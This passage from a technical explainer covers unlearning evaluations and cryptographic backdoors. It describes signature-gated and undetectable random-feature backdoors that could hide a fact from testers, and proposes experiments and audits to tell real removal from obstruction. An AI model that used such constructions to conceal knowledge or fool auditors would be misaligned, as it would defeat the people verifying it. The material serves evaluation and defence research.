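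Without the private key, no efficient algorithm can find an input on which the modified classifier and the original differ, even given all the weights. Fine-tuning data won't contain valid signatures, so the signature check gives the same negative result on every example. In natural versions of the design, the weights that perform the check then have zero gradient, so fine-tuning doesn't change them. If a developer stored the WHO date behind such a check, the model would have both properties Roger describes.

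However, the theorem protects the password, not what is behind it. Someone who examined the weights might notice the signature check and read the date without opening it. A developer could prevent this by encrypting the dates as well, but a short password can't hide many dates in Shannon's sense. Let $K$ be the password and $Y$ the whole list of dates. If the weights and the password together determine the dates, then

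$$I(Y;\theta) \ge H(Y) - H(K)$$

A thousand independent dates from one century amount to about 6,640 bits. A random 128-bit password can supply at most 128 of those bits, so the weights must contain at least about 6,500 bits about the dates, even if no feasible computation can extract them.

### Backdoors that the weights do not reveal

A second construction by Goldwasser and colleagues holds up even when the tester can examine every weight. It uses a simple network that classifies an input $x$ by computing

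$$h(x) = \text{sign}\left(\sum_i w_i \cos\big(2\pi(g_i \cdot x + b_i)\big)\right)$$

The vectors $g_i$ and the shifts $b_i$ are random and fixed, and training adjusts only the $w_i$. A dishonest developer picks a secret vector $v$, then draws each $g_i$ from a distribution that makes $g_i \cdot v$ almost exactly a whole number plus one half. Adding $v$ to any input then shifts every cosine by half a turn, which reverses its sign and therefore the network's answer.

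By the theorem, no efficient algorithm can tell this network from an honestly trained one with more than a negligible advantage over guessing, even if it has all the weights and the training data. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The proof assumes that at least one of two problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) is hard even for quantum computers. Much of the cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers relies on similar assumptions. The backdoor works on every input only if the network's scores are not too close to zero.

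This result gives another way to hide the WHO date. A developer could plant the backdoor if the year is 1948 and train the network honestly if it is 1949. Anyone with $v$ could add it to a few inputs and see whether the answers reverse. If the lattice assumption holds, no one else could efficiently work out the year from the weights. The weights also look just like those from honest training, whereas in the earlier example of an encrypted bit, someone might notice the encrypted text among them.

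The theorem makes it hard to defend a claim that no procedure could recover a fact. Experiments can test only feasible procedures, and the theorem describes weights on which all of these would fail even though the information is there. The narrower claim that nobody could recover the fact with a given amount of computation may well be true of such weights, but only for people who don't have the key.

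Ordinary training is not known to produce structures like these. In each construction, someone chooses a secret and designs part of the network around it, which methods like RMU don't do. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their second construction as a proof of concept. It applies to a network with a single hidden layer of fixed random weights. In 2022 they left open whether such a backdoor could survive further gradient descent. Under a different assumption, they extended the construction to a network with a more common kind of unit, but that network also has only one hidden layer.

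That is a good reason not to suspect cryptography whenever retraining fails on an ordinary unlearned model. It is less reassuring for tamper-resistant training, which is designed to make recovery procedures fail and needs only a simple obstacle to do so. It also doesn't apply when a developer wants to deceive the tester.

### Telling removal from obstruction

Some experiments give different results depending on whether the facts are gone or something is blocking the optimiser.

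| Experiment | If the facts are gone | If something blocks fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Teach the model unrelated new facts | It learns normally | It may learn slowly or become unstable |
| Teach it the missing facts and compare it with a never-trained control | It learns about as fast as the control | It may learn more slowly than the control |
| Repeat RTT with other settings and optimisers | The held-out facts stay missing | The held-out facts may return |

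SpecDef would fail the first experiment because it disrupts fine-tuning on every subject. RepNoise would probably pass, since it learned five harmless writing tasks about as well as the original model. In the second experiment, however, a model like RepNoise could stand out by learning less than a network that started with no knowledge. A model with separate gates might instead learn the missing fact faster than the control, because it would have to open only one gate.

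Testers can also check whether RTT still works on models with a particular defence. They could create a model known to contain the hidden facts, as Deeb and Roger did by freezing the layers that stored them, and then apply the developer's tamper-resistant training to it. If RTT no longer recovers the facts, its failure on the developer's own model is only weak evidence that the facts were removed.

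Passing all these checks would make obstruction less likely, but stronger evidence for removal comes from how the weights were produced. A developer can show that the training text never contained the facts, or that the released weights come from a copy saved before the model learned them. For a new unlearning method, researchers could train many small models on histories that differ only in the answer, apply the method, and test whether a classifier can identify each model's history from its final weights. An auditor who doesn't trust the developer would have to verify the random numbers used in training as well as the data and the code, because the second backdoor requires tampering only with the random numbers.
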